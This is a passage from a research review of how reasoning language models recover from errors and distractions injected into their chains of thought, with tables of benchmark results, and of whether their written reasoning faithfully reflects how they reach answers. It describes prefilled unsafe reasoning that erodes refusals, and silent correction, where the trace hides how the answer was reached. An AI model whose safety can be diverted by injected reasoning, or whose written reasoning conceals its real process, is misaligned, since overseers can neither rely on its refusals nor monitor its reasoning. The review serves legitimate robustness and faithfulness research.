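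Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. If models learn self-correction from examples, the kind of correction in the examples presumably matters too. Reasoning traces contain many examples of doubting a calculation, but probably few of noticing that the reasoning addresses the wrong question, because a model working alone rarely starts on somebody else's question. That would fit the failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model checked its steps but not whether it was answering the right question.

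### Finding the first wrong step

Yang and colleagues asked only whether a whole text was right or wrong. In BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of error-finding tasks that Tyen and colleagues describe in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models have to locate the first error. Tyen and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 solve five kinds of problem, then numbered the steps of each solution. The problems involve closing sequences of brackets, ordering objects from clues, doing arithmetic with several operations, tracking objects as people swap them, and sorting words alphabetically.

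Von Recum and colleagues tested all five R1-Distill models from the recognition test on this benchmark. The table shows the percentage of errors each model located, with three other models included for comparison. The Qwen3 rows are useful because the two models have the same size and architecture but only one is a reasoning model.

| Model | Brackets | Ordering | Arithmetic | Tracking | Sorting |
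|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B (Qwen) | 19.6 | 17.5 | 88.2 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| R1-Distill 8B (Llama) | 10.3 | 14.0 | 70.8 | 54.7 | 13.8 |
| R1-Distill 14B (Qwen) | 39.7 | 30.1 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 25.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B (Qwen) | 42.4 | 31.4 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 30.7 |
| R1-Distill 70B (Llama) | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
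| OpenAI o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The R1-Distill models find most arithmetic errors but miss most errors in ordering and sorting. Their poor overall recognition of incorrect text therefore comes from some tasks more than others, and would probably change with a different choice of questions. Judging by the two Qwen3 models, reasoning training helps a lot with brackets and sorting but hardly at all with arithmetic and tracking.

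Within each base family, larger models are better at finding errors. Averaged over the five tasks, scores rise with size from 43% to 54% and then 56% for the models built on Qwen, and from 33% to 51% for those built on Llama. The largest model of all still scores below the ones with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The improvement within each family makes poor error detection a less likely explanation for the larger models' weaker recovery from short irrelevant text.

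### A signal that the text does not show

A model may register an error internally and write nothing about it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such a signal in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to predicting the next. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that weighs these numbers and estimates whether the reasoning has led to a wrong answer:

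p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning, w and b are the parameters the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On 200 new problems, the probe reached 0.852 for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model. However, when asked to rate their confidence on a scale up to 5, models gave nearly the same rating for wrong traces (4.55) as for right ones (4.87).

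The probe may be measuring how hard a question is, rather than detecting a mistake that the model has internally registered but not stated. Models make more errors on hard questions, so a measure of difficulty would also predict errors. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem. For the chat models, wrong traces generally still had higher error scores. For R1-Distill, the only reasoning model in the study, the difference was in the opposite direction and not statistically significant, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. The evidence that the probe detects the particular error is therefore weakest for this model.

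Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to repair the reasoning of two Qwen2.5 chat models. Removing the error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and asking the model to revise lowered it by 3. Copying hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt sharply reduced accuracy, to 0% in one setting. They conclude that the signal reflects how the reasoning is going but doesn't cause what happens next. They did not report these repairs for the R1-Distill model.

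An informal investigation of the same 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model suggests that a direction in its hidden states helps determine whether it doubts a statement. The investigator cut reasoning traces off about halfway, changed the last number in some of them, and computed the direction as the average difference between the hidden states with and without the false number. Strengthening the direction made the model doubt correct statements, and suppressing it made the model carry on past false ones. The direction was active at the wrong number, before any correction. In the model's own unaltered traces, it sometimes became active at an error that the model never corrected.

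The two findings are compatible, because a probe trained on final answers can find a different direction from a comparison of single changed numbers, and making a model write "Wait" is easier than making it reason well. The informal work kept only the 44% of altered traces in which the false number clearly made the model more likely to object, so it provides little evidence about errors without that effect. If the direction does track errors, it suggests that some failures to recover happen after the model has detected the problem. Neither study injected irrelevant text, and reasoning that is correct but answers the wrong question might not activate an error signal.

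### Newer tests

Li and Goyal ran the closest thing to a replication. They also inserted irrelevant reasoning, using 15 open-weight models from 2025, and found that it did the most damage when it came at the very start. Research from 2026 has moved towards other designs, mostly using models' own mistakes.

*SteadyThought* (2026) describes one such test. The researchers collected traces in which the model's first line of thought was wrong, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had the model continue from that thought. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model reached the right answer 13.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B 23.5%. Questions on which a model starts out wrong tend to be hard for it, so without a fresh clean run on the same questions, nobody can tell how much the wrong start lowered accuracy, even though these figures look as bad as the worst injection results. Extra training meant to stop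 models from switching approach too often raised the figures to 20.3% and 26.6%, so teaching a model to persist with an approach need not make it worse at recovering from a bad one.

Results are more favourable when no text is injected into the reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary chat models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, though chat models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. A model that fails without interference is usually still working on the right question, and reasoning training has given models practice with that kind of failure.

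Some developers now train models to recover from unhelpful reasoning. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) presents a method that starts a model from the openings of failed attempts and rewards it only if it recovers. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses prefilling to repair the reasoning of two 2026 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One run resumes just before an error, and another first adds a correction. A researcher could use the same set-up to insert the opening of an unrelated problem instead and test whether the weakness of the 2025 models persists.

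## Recovery partway through a model's own reasoning

Yang and colleagues injected unhelpful text before the tested model had written anything about the question. In ordinary use, a model usually goes wrong later, after it has restated the question and done some of the work. Two studies therefore inserted text partway through traces that the tested models had written themselves. Von Recum and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that models nearly always recovered. Li and Goyal (October 2025) found that models failed on about a quarter of the mathematics questions they had previously solved eight times out of eight. Five models appear in both studies, so differences between the tests probably explain most of the disagreement.

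### Changing a single step

Von Recum and colleagues started from correct traces by nine open-weight models. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and cut it off after the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length in characters. They then applied one of their interventions to the last remaining step, or to the whole remaining trace for paraphrasing, and let the model continue.

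Each model produced 280 continuations per problem, eight for each combination of seven interventions and five insertion points. Every model had already solved all the problems, which included 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 logic puzzles. In total, the experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

The table shows percentage scores in mathematics when the text was inserted 10% of the way through the trace. Several scores don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 600, so they appear to be averages over individual continuations rather than majority scores.

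| Model | Correct step | Paraphrase | Wikipedia paragraph | Random characters | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (Qwen) | 85.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill 7B (Qwen) | 97.4 | 86.3 | 93.2 | 89.0 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B (Llama) | 93.3 | 77.9 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 97.1 | 87.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 84.0 |
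| R1-Distill 14B (Qwen) | 99.0 | 81.3 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 91.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill 32B (Qwen) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 94.4 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 94.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 48.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.1 | 84.7 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 96.6 |

For most models, inserting a wrong step or a false fact lowered scores by at most a point or two compared with inserting a correct step.

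Von Recum and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, but this conclusion depends heavily on the smallest model's results. Among the R1-Distill models built on Qwen, the score after a wrong step rises from 81.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 96.8% at 7 billion, and hardly changes at larger sizes. After an unrelated opening, the 7-billion-parameter model does slightly better than the two larger ones.

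After a single sentence that began an unrelated topic, EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered less than half the time on mathematics problems and 51.6% of the time on science problems. Its mathematics score rose to 80.4% when the sentence came 90% of the way through the trace. Later insertion usually helped, but QwQ-32B's score fell from 84.7% to 76.5% when the Wikipedia paragraph came later.

Repeated errors lowered the stronger models' accuracy only slightly more than a single error did. On the logic puzzles, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% with one wrong step and 99.1% with five. The 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model fell from 98.4% to 93.4%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one from 63.4% to 45.6%.

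In another experiment, one model wrote the first 30% of the reasoning trace and a different model continued it after the intervention. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, compared with 99.3% in its own traces. The smaller model recovered on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, compared with 65.3% in its own traces. Recovery depended much more on which model finished the trace than on which started it.

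### Expressions of doubt

Recoveries often begin with an expression of doubt. After the Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number, followed by "Let me refocus." After an opening about bias in machine learning, it continued with an example about facial recognition before writing that it had gone off track. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then checked the step and accepted it.

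To measure doubt, von Recum and colleagues used a language model to check whether each of the 20 sentences after an intervention indicated that the earlier reasoning contained an error or irrelevant material. The doubt score is the share of sentences flagged this way. It was 0.153 in traces without an intervention. The score rose immediately after the interventions, with the smallest rise after the benign ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

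The researchers checked the judge on 400 sentences, half of them doubtful. It recognised 99.5% of the doubtful sentences but also flagged 12% of the others. If it made mistakes at the same rates in ordinary traces, the true share of doubtful sentences, d, would satisfy

0.995d + 0.12(1 − d) = 0.153

This gives d ≈ 0.04, so most of the sentences that contribute to the baseline of 0.153 might not express doubt. A low figure would be consistent with *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, in which only 3–10% of the chunks of a reasoning trace revise an earlier step. The doubt scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring absolute levels of doubt.

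Traces that reached the right answer contained slightly more doubt than those that did not. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports a stronger association for mistakes that models make on their own. Self-correction predicted success only modestly overall, but among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction had a recovery rate 39 points higher than those without it. Neither result establishes that doubt causes recovery. Detecting an error may make a model more likely both to write "wait" and to fix the error.

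### Why a harmless rewording hurts

The paraphrasing results are the best evidence that doubt matters. The doubt score was 0.068 in the reworded part of the trace and 0.076 in the model's continuation, about half the baseline. This fits von Recum and colleagues' explanation that accuracy falls because paraphrasing removes hesitant phrases.

Paraphrasing may also have changed the meaning of some traces, but that would explain only part of the drop in scores. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 reworded mathematics traces equivalent to the originals. The 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 18 points lower at the 10% point after paraphrasing than after a correct step. Even if every faulty rewording led to a wrong answer, this would account for only about 7 of those points.

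Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the loss of accuracy either. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of the R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters by about 60%, and all three lost accuracy. But QwQ-32B's traces shrank by 44% with almost no loss, and Llama-Nemotron-8B's score fell to 80.4% even though its traces more than tripled in length.

A more direct test would compare two rewordings of the same trace, one that keeps the hesitant phrases and one that removes them. If only the version without those phrases lowered accuracy, their absence would be the likely cause.

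Von Recum and colleagues tried adding doubt by appending the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic puzzles. At the 10% insertion point, this raised majority scores by an average of 20.5 points after an unrelated opening, but only 3.0 points after paraphrasing and 0.9 points after a wrong step, where recovery had little room to improve. The small gain after paraphrasing is weak evidence against the doubt explanation, because one word does not restore a cautious style throughout the trace.

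The large gain after an unrelated opening contrasts with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose "But wait" sentence helped much less with irrelevant text than with incorrect text, plausibly because the trace in their test contained nothing about the real question. Here, the trace includes the model's own earlier work on the problem, which it can use to recover.

### What resuming costs

Recovery can take many extra tokens. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 53% to 665%, depending on the model, when averaged over the insertion points. Inserting a correct step from another model changed the length by less than 14% for eight of the nine models, so stopping and resuming a trace has little effect on its length for most models.

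The exception is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces became about five times as long after a correct step. The other six interventions lengthened them by 331% to 625%. This model skews the averages. A correct step lengthened traces by 50% across all nine models, but by 6% when Phi-4-reasoning-plus is excluded.

If a model kept half of its trace and then wrote a complete new solution of the usual length, the trace would grow by only 50%, so starting the problem again would not explain a fivefold increase. Phi-4-reasoning-plus may sometimes have repeated itself until it reached the output limit, which would also help explain why it got only 91.9% of continuations right after a correct step. Or very large percentage increases on a few short traces may have dominated the average. Resuming itself seems to disrupt this model, perhaps because the resumed text differs from the format it was trained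 on. Its longer traces and lower scores are therefore poor evidence about how it handles errors.

### A longer distraction

Li and Goyal used much longer text, the first fifth of the model's trace for a different question. They inserted it 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the original trace, using 200 questions that all 15 models could reliably solve.

Recovery averaged 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% across the 14 models tested in code. Performance on ordinary benchmarks predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Size also predicted recovery poorly, since the recovery rates of the five models with 32 billion parameters ranged from 29.3% to 79.7%.

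The source and length of the distracting text had little effect on these results. When Li and Goyal took the text from five other models, AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.9% of the time, and no model's score changed by more than about 8 points. Doubling the length of the text, with questions chosen separately, lowered average recovery from 51.4% to 47.5% at the four insertion points they used for both lengths.

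Who wrote the injected text may matter more when the text addresses the right question but contains errors. In *SCOPE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model continued flawed reasoning written by a weaker model. Its recovery rate was up to 19.4 points higher when it had assigned a high probability to the words in that reasoning. But the low-probability reasoning might have come from harder questions, which could explain the difference.

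Li and Goyal also tested whether models could build on correct openings from stronger models. Even with this help, none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2% of a shared set of mathematics problems that they could rarely solve alone. On code problems, the best model solved 47.3%. The easily distracted models also made little use of correct reasoning, so they were not simply following whatever text they received.

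### The opening paragraph

The distraction did the most harm at the very start of the trace. The table shows recovery rates in mathematics for eight of the models and the average for all 15. The second column comes from an additional experiment, in which the distraction followed the first paragraph of the model's original trace.

| Model | At the start | At the start, first paragraph kept | At 20% | At 60% | At 80% |
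|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 44.0 | 89.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 21.0 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 | 95.5 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5 | 55.0 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
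| Average of all 15 | 55.9 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 |

Models usually begin a trace by restating the question and do little problem-solving there. Keeping the first paragraph of the trace raised average recovery by nearly 29 points. Li and Goyal conclude that the restatement anchors the later reasoning, even though it adds no information beyond the user's message.

Some of that gain may have another cause. Recovery in the additional experiment was also about 10 points higher at 20%, 40% and 60% of the trace, where the main test should already have left the first paragraph in place, so something else must have differed between the two experiments. If that difference had a similar effect at the start, the restated question would account for about 18 of the 29 points, which is still a large effect for a paragraph that contributes almost nothing to the solution.

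### Why the studies disagree about size

The table also shows the effect of model size reversing within a single family. Among the R1-Distill models built on Qwen, the 32-billion-parameter model recovers least often when the distraction comes at the start of the reasoning and most often when it comes 60% or 80% of the way through. Yang and colleagues, who inserted text only at the start, found that smaller models recovered more often from short irrelevant text. Von Recum and colleagues, who never inserted text before the 10% point, found that larger models recovered more often.

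A safety experiment that injected text at the start of the reasoning fits the same pattern. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave R1-Distill models requests they should refuse and began each model's trace with 200 words of reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least safe of the family. The share of safe responses from the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.2% to 35.1%, a larger drop than for any of the smaller models.

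Keeping the first paragraph of a model's reasoning, which restates the question, isn't enough to restore the usual advantage of size. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model still recovered less often than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model also doesn't overtake the smaller one in every family when the text is inserted later. Qwen3-32B recovered less often than Qwen3-1.7B at every insertion point, although the difference shrank from 64.5 points at the start of the reasoning to 15.5 points 80% of the way through.

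The insertion point also doesn't explain why the two mid-trace studies report such different levels of recovery. The table compares their results for the five models they share. Both studies inserted text that opens an unrelated topic, but von Recum and colleagues used a single sentence, while Li and Goyal used a fifth of a trace.

| Model | Fifth of a trace, at 20% | Fifth of a trace, at 40% | One sentence, at 30% |
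|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.0 | 64.0 | 83.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 77.0 | 79.0 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 81.5 | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 70.5 | 78.5 | 97.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 86.5 | 92.0 |

The length of the distraction is a more likely cause of the difference than the choice of questions. Li and Goyal required eight correct answers out of eight from all 15 models, so their questions were probably easier for these models and the selection effect weaker. Both should have raised their recovery rates, yet the rates are lower. Doubling an already long distraction had little effect, but after a single-sentence distraction the model's own work is only a line or two back. The joining phrase might also matter, because "Wait. Let me think" makes the change of subject look deliberate.

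The results suggest that larger models are better at returning to work they have already begun, but are more easily diverted by a long insertion before they have started. This is an inference from studies that used different questions and texts. To test it, a researcher could give the four R1-Distill models built on Qwen the same questions and independently vary how much of its own reasoning the model has written (nothing, a restated question, or a third of a solution) and how long the distraction is (a sentence or a fifth of a trace). Each combination would need a control run that resumes the trace with nothing inserted. If the inference is right, the largest model should do worse than the others only when a long distraction comes before it has done any work. Another version could begin the trace with the researcher's restatement of the question, to test whether the restatement has to be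 in the model's own words.

### What models inherit from their teachers

Models of equal size differ so much that training must matter a lot. The published models differ in too many ways to tell which part of training is responsible, so Li and Goyal trained their own models.

Li and Goyal first tested the effect of the teacher, the model whose traces a smaller student model learns to imitate. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups of students scored about the same on an ordinary mathematics benchmark. But after 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others, just as their teacher did. The training data contained no wrong solutions, so the students must have picked up the weakness from how the teacher reasons. Li and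 Goyal call this its reasoning style, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the style causes the weakness.

Li and Goyal then took students of AM-Thinking-32B that had stopped improving and trained them further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The problems contained no inserted distractions, but recovery still rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points and reached the level of the other students. Benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6 points. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation exposes a model only to successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them.

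Results from two published models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, support this. Both were made by further training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with reinforcement learning. They recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original model. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee robustness, since AM-Thinking-32B was also trained with it and was not robust.

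Reinforcement learning often lengthens a model's reasoning, but length alone isn't enough to explain these gains. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tests this with 193 pairs of partial solutions that differ in one digit of the last step. When a change to the model only lengthened its reasoning, the model recovered from the wrong digit in at most 17.9% of cases, compared with 42.9% to 52.6% after full reinforcement learning, depending on the random seed. The paper leaves open whether the trained model had become better at noticing errors, had memorised phrases of self-correction, or ignored the partial solution and started again.

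Li and Goyal also looked at the amount of training data. LIMO-32B, trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples, had the lowest recovery in mathematics of all the models (29.3%). In Li and Goyal's own experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, small datasets did not always lead to poor recovery. But recovery varied widely between versions of the model saved at different points in training, even when their benchmark scores were similar, so a developer could not use those scores alone to choose which version to release. With about 8,000 examples, recovery varied much less.

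### Training on flawed openings

Developers can also train for recovery directly, by injecting flawed text during reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues did this for safety with a method called RECAP. They started the reasoning trace with text that leaned towards helping for some harmful requests and towards refusing for some harmless ones. The model continued from there and received a reward based only on its final response. Training applied only to the text the model generated, so it did not learn to write the flawed opening.

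The main comparison was between RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. On harmful requests where the reasoning began with a flawed opening, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model gave safe responses 79.2% of the time after ordinary training and 98.7% after RECAP. Its helpfulness on harmless requests that sounded dangerous also rose, from 78.0% to 91.9% on one benchmark. A 14-billion-parameter model improved as much on the flawed openings but did not change on that benchmark. Math scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

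Peng and colleagues then varied three features of the training:

- **Share of harmful requests with a flawed opening.** Safety was best at intermediate shares, and they settled on half. When every such request had a flawed opening, the model did not learn to start its own reasoning safely.
- **Length of the opening.** Openings of up to 500 words generally improved safety as they got longer. At 700 words, both safety and helpfulness declined.
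- **Content of the opening.** Openings with safe reasoning led to worse results than no openings at all, probably because the model could earn the reward by just continuing them.

A similar method for mathematics led to the same conclusion about content. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, began the traces of Qwen3 base models with parts of wrong solutions by a weaker model. They adjusted the amount separately for each problem, using the share a of 16 attempts that recovered:

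new fraction = old fraction + 0.2 × (a − 0.75)

If the model recovers in 15 of the 16 attempts, for example, it is shown about 4 percentage points more of the wrong solution next time, up to a limit of half the solution. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% across five benchmarks with nothing injected after this training, compared with 39.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36.6% after training with correct openings.

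The recovery gap also depended on the source of the errors. Xu and colleagues tracked it during training runs with different kinds of opening. The model's own earlier mistakes caused the largest gap at first, but by the last 200 steps of the comparison it had shrunk to 2.2 points, while the weaker model's mistakes still caused a gap of 3.9 points. The drawback was that responses during training were nearly twice as long as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

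Other work uses the model's own failures. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores unsafe openings that a model has produced and trains it to recover from them. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains the model to imitate continuations that recovered from its own errors, without using reinforcement learning.

### When the test becomes a training target

After developers train a model on injected text, a high recovery rate may no longer show that it can detect bad reasoning in general, because the model could also score well by discarding whatever comes first in its trace. A test must include correct openings as well as wrong ones to distinguish these explanations.

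*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* reports such a test for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The researchers compared the original model, versions trained to recover from their own wrong openings, and a version trained on new problems of medium difficulty. On 131 mathematics questions, each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong or correct solutions. The table gives each model's accuracy after wrong and correct openings.

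| Version of the model | No opening | Wrong opening | Correct opening | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 32.0 |
| Trained on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 | 36.0 |
| Trained on wrong openings of adjusted length | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 | 18.6 |
| Trained on wrong openings cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 15.6 |

Training on wrong openings cut the loss from a wrong opening by roughly half or more, but it also reduced the gain from a correct one by about 8 points. The models' answers came to depend less on either kind of opening, as they would if the models had partly learned to start again. If the models had become better at telling correct openings from wrong ones, the loss would have shrunk and the gain would have stayed the same. Relying less on the opening is useful when a model has made a mistake, but less so when its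 trace contains a correct tool result or a colleague's sound work.

Training on medium-difficulty problems raised ordinary accuracy just as much but made the model slightly more vulnerable to wrong openings. Recovery therefore depended on the particular training, and getting better at mathematics was not enough to produce it.

More evidence supports a general effect for RECAP. Peng and colleagues trained with openings written by one model and tested with openings written by another, and safety also improved on adversarial requests with nothing injected. On a set of those requests, the 14-billion-parameter model revised or questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. However, these results all concern safety, and the researchers leave applying the method to mathematical errors for future work.

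A stricter test would insert a kind of text that was absent from training, at a point in the trace where training never inserted any. For example, a developer who has trained a model to recover from wrong reasoning at the start of a trace could insert reasoning about a different question halfway through and, in a separate run, insert correct reasoning at the same point. A model with a general ability to judge its own reasoning should discard the irrelevant reasoning and use the correct reasoning.

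## Robust reasoning and faithful reasoning

A model that gives the right answer despite an injected error is robust. But if it never mentions the error, its written reasoning contains a false step followed by a right answer, which gives readers reason to doubt that the reasoning produced the answer. This outcome counts as a success in studies of robustness but as a failure in many studies of faithfulness.

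### One error, four outcomes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a question that shows how reasoning can have one of these two properties without the other. In an invented population, 30% of people own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The share of the whole population that owns at least four is therefore 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning. A model can then continue in four main ways, shown here with invented examples.

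| Outcome | Continuation of the trace | Final answer | Did the model recover? | Does the trace explain the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects openly | "Wait, the question says 24%, not 20%. 24% of 30% is 7.2%." | 7.2% | yes | yes |
| Corrects silently | "So 24% of 30% is 7.2%." | 7.2% | yes | disputed |
| Follows the error through | "So 20% of 30% is 6%." | 6% | no | yes |
| Follows the error but answers otherwise | "So 20% of 30% is 6%." | 7.2% | yes, if only the answer counts | no |

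Open correction is the best outcome for both robustness and faithfulness. If the model follows the error through, the user gets a wrong answer, but someone checking the trace could find out why. Phan and colleagues often saw the last outcome in R1-Distill models.

### Unchanged answers as evidence of reasoning after the fact

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. Another model rewrote one of these sentences to include a mistake, and the chat model continued from there and chose an answer. The researchers took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is settled.

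They plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the mistake, and measured the area above the curve, which is roughly the share of mistakes that changed the answer. It was 0.52 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.07 for the easy science questions of ARC. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easy science questions was 96% either way. But reasoning can affect answers without making them much more accurate. On the logic questions of LogiQA, the area was 0.31, although reasoning improved accuracy by only one point.

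Larger models seemed less faithful. Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes by how often a model's answer differed with and without reasoning, a simpler measure that closely predicted the results of the planted-mistake test. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. If the larger model also resists planted mistakes more often, the same behaviour would count as an improvement in a robustness study.

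The television question shows a weakness in using multiple-choice answers. The model followed the mistake to 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. A model that picked the closest option would have chosen 7.2%, the original answer, and the test would have counted it as ignoring the mistake.

A larger problem is that the measure does not distinguish open from silent correction, since either can leave the answer unchanged. Lanham and colleagues did not present any one test as conclusive, and they noted that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning. Their reading of the test is still in use. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no result with the drop in the original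 answer's probability after corruption. This detects smaller effects, but a model that openly rejects the error and stays confident would still look unfaithful.

### Telling open from silent correction

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated the two kinds of correction. They took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for mathematics word problems, changed a number in each, and let each model continue its own altered solution. They checked by hand that the error would change the final answer if the model carried it through. They called a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identified the error and unfaithful if it didn't. They labelled the continuations by hand because they could not get a language model to do it accurately.

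All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones with the larger error. In the other two models, most of the increase came from silent corrections. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes raised open correction in all three and generally reduced silent correction. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. The opposite trends support this, but they vary too much between models to show what the mechanisms are.

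Silent correction may be much rarer when nobody injects errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no cases of it in ordinary reasoning, except where the models had probably seen the questions in training. This makes sense, because an injected error often contradicts something the model can easily work out, while the model's own errors tend to involve things that are hard for it to work out.

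In Jia and Mu's experiments, 45.3% of Gemma-2-9B's continuations silently bypassed the error, 26.9% openly corrected it and 27.8% followed it. On GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy, 94.5% silently bypassed the error and only 1.6% openly corrected it. On MMLU, 41.5% silently bypassed it and 36.3% openly corrected it. A model that works through multiple-choice options in writing has more chances to reject one explicitly.

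The split between open and silent depends heavily on the judge. When Jia and Mu gave a language model four versions of the instructions for labelling the 15,336 continuations that hadn't followed the error, the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. People can make the distinction reliably, since two annotators agreed on 97.4% of 500 continuations when they could also label an error as followed. The original labels matched the annotators' consensus on only 76.0%, mostly because the judge had counted silent corrections as open ones, so silent bypass was probably even more common than the main figures suggest.

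### Inserted steps and altered conclusions

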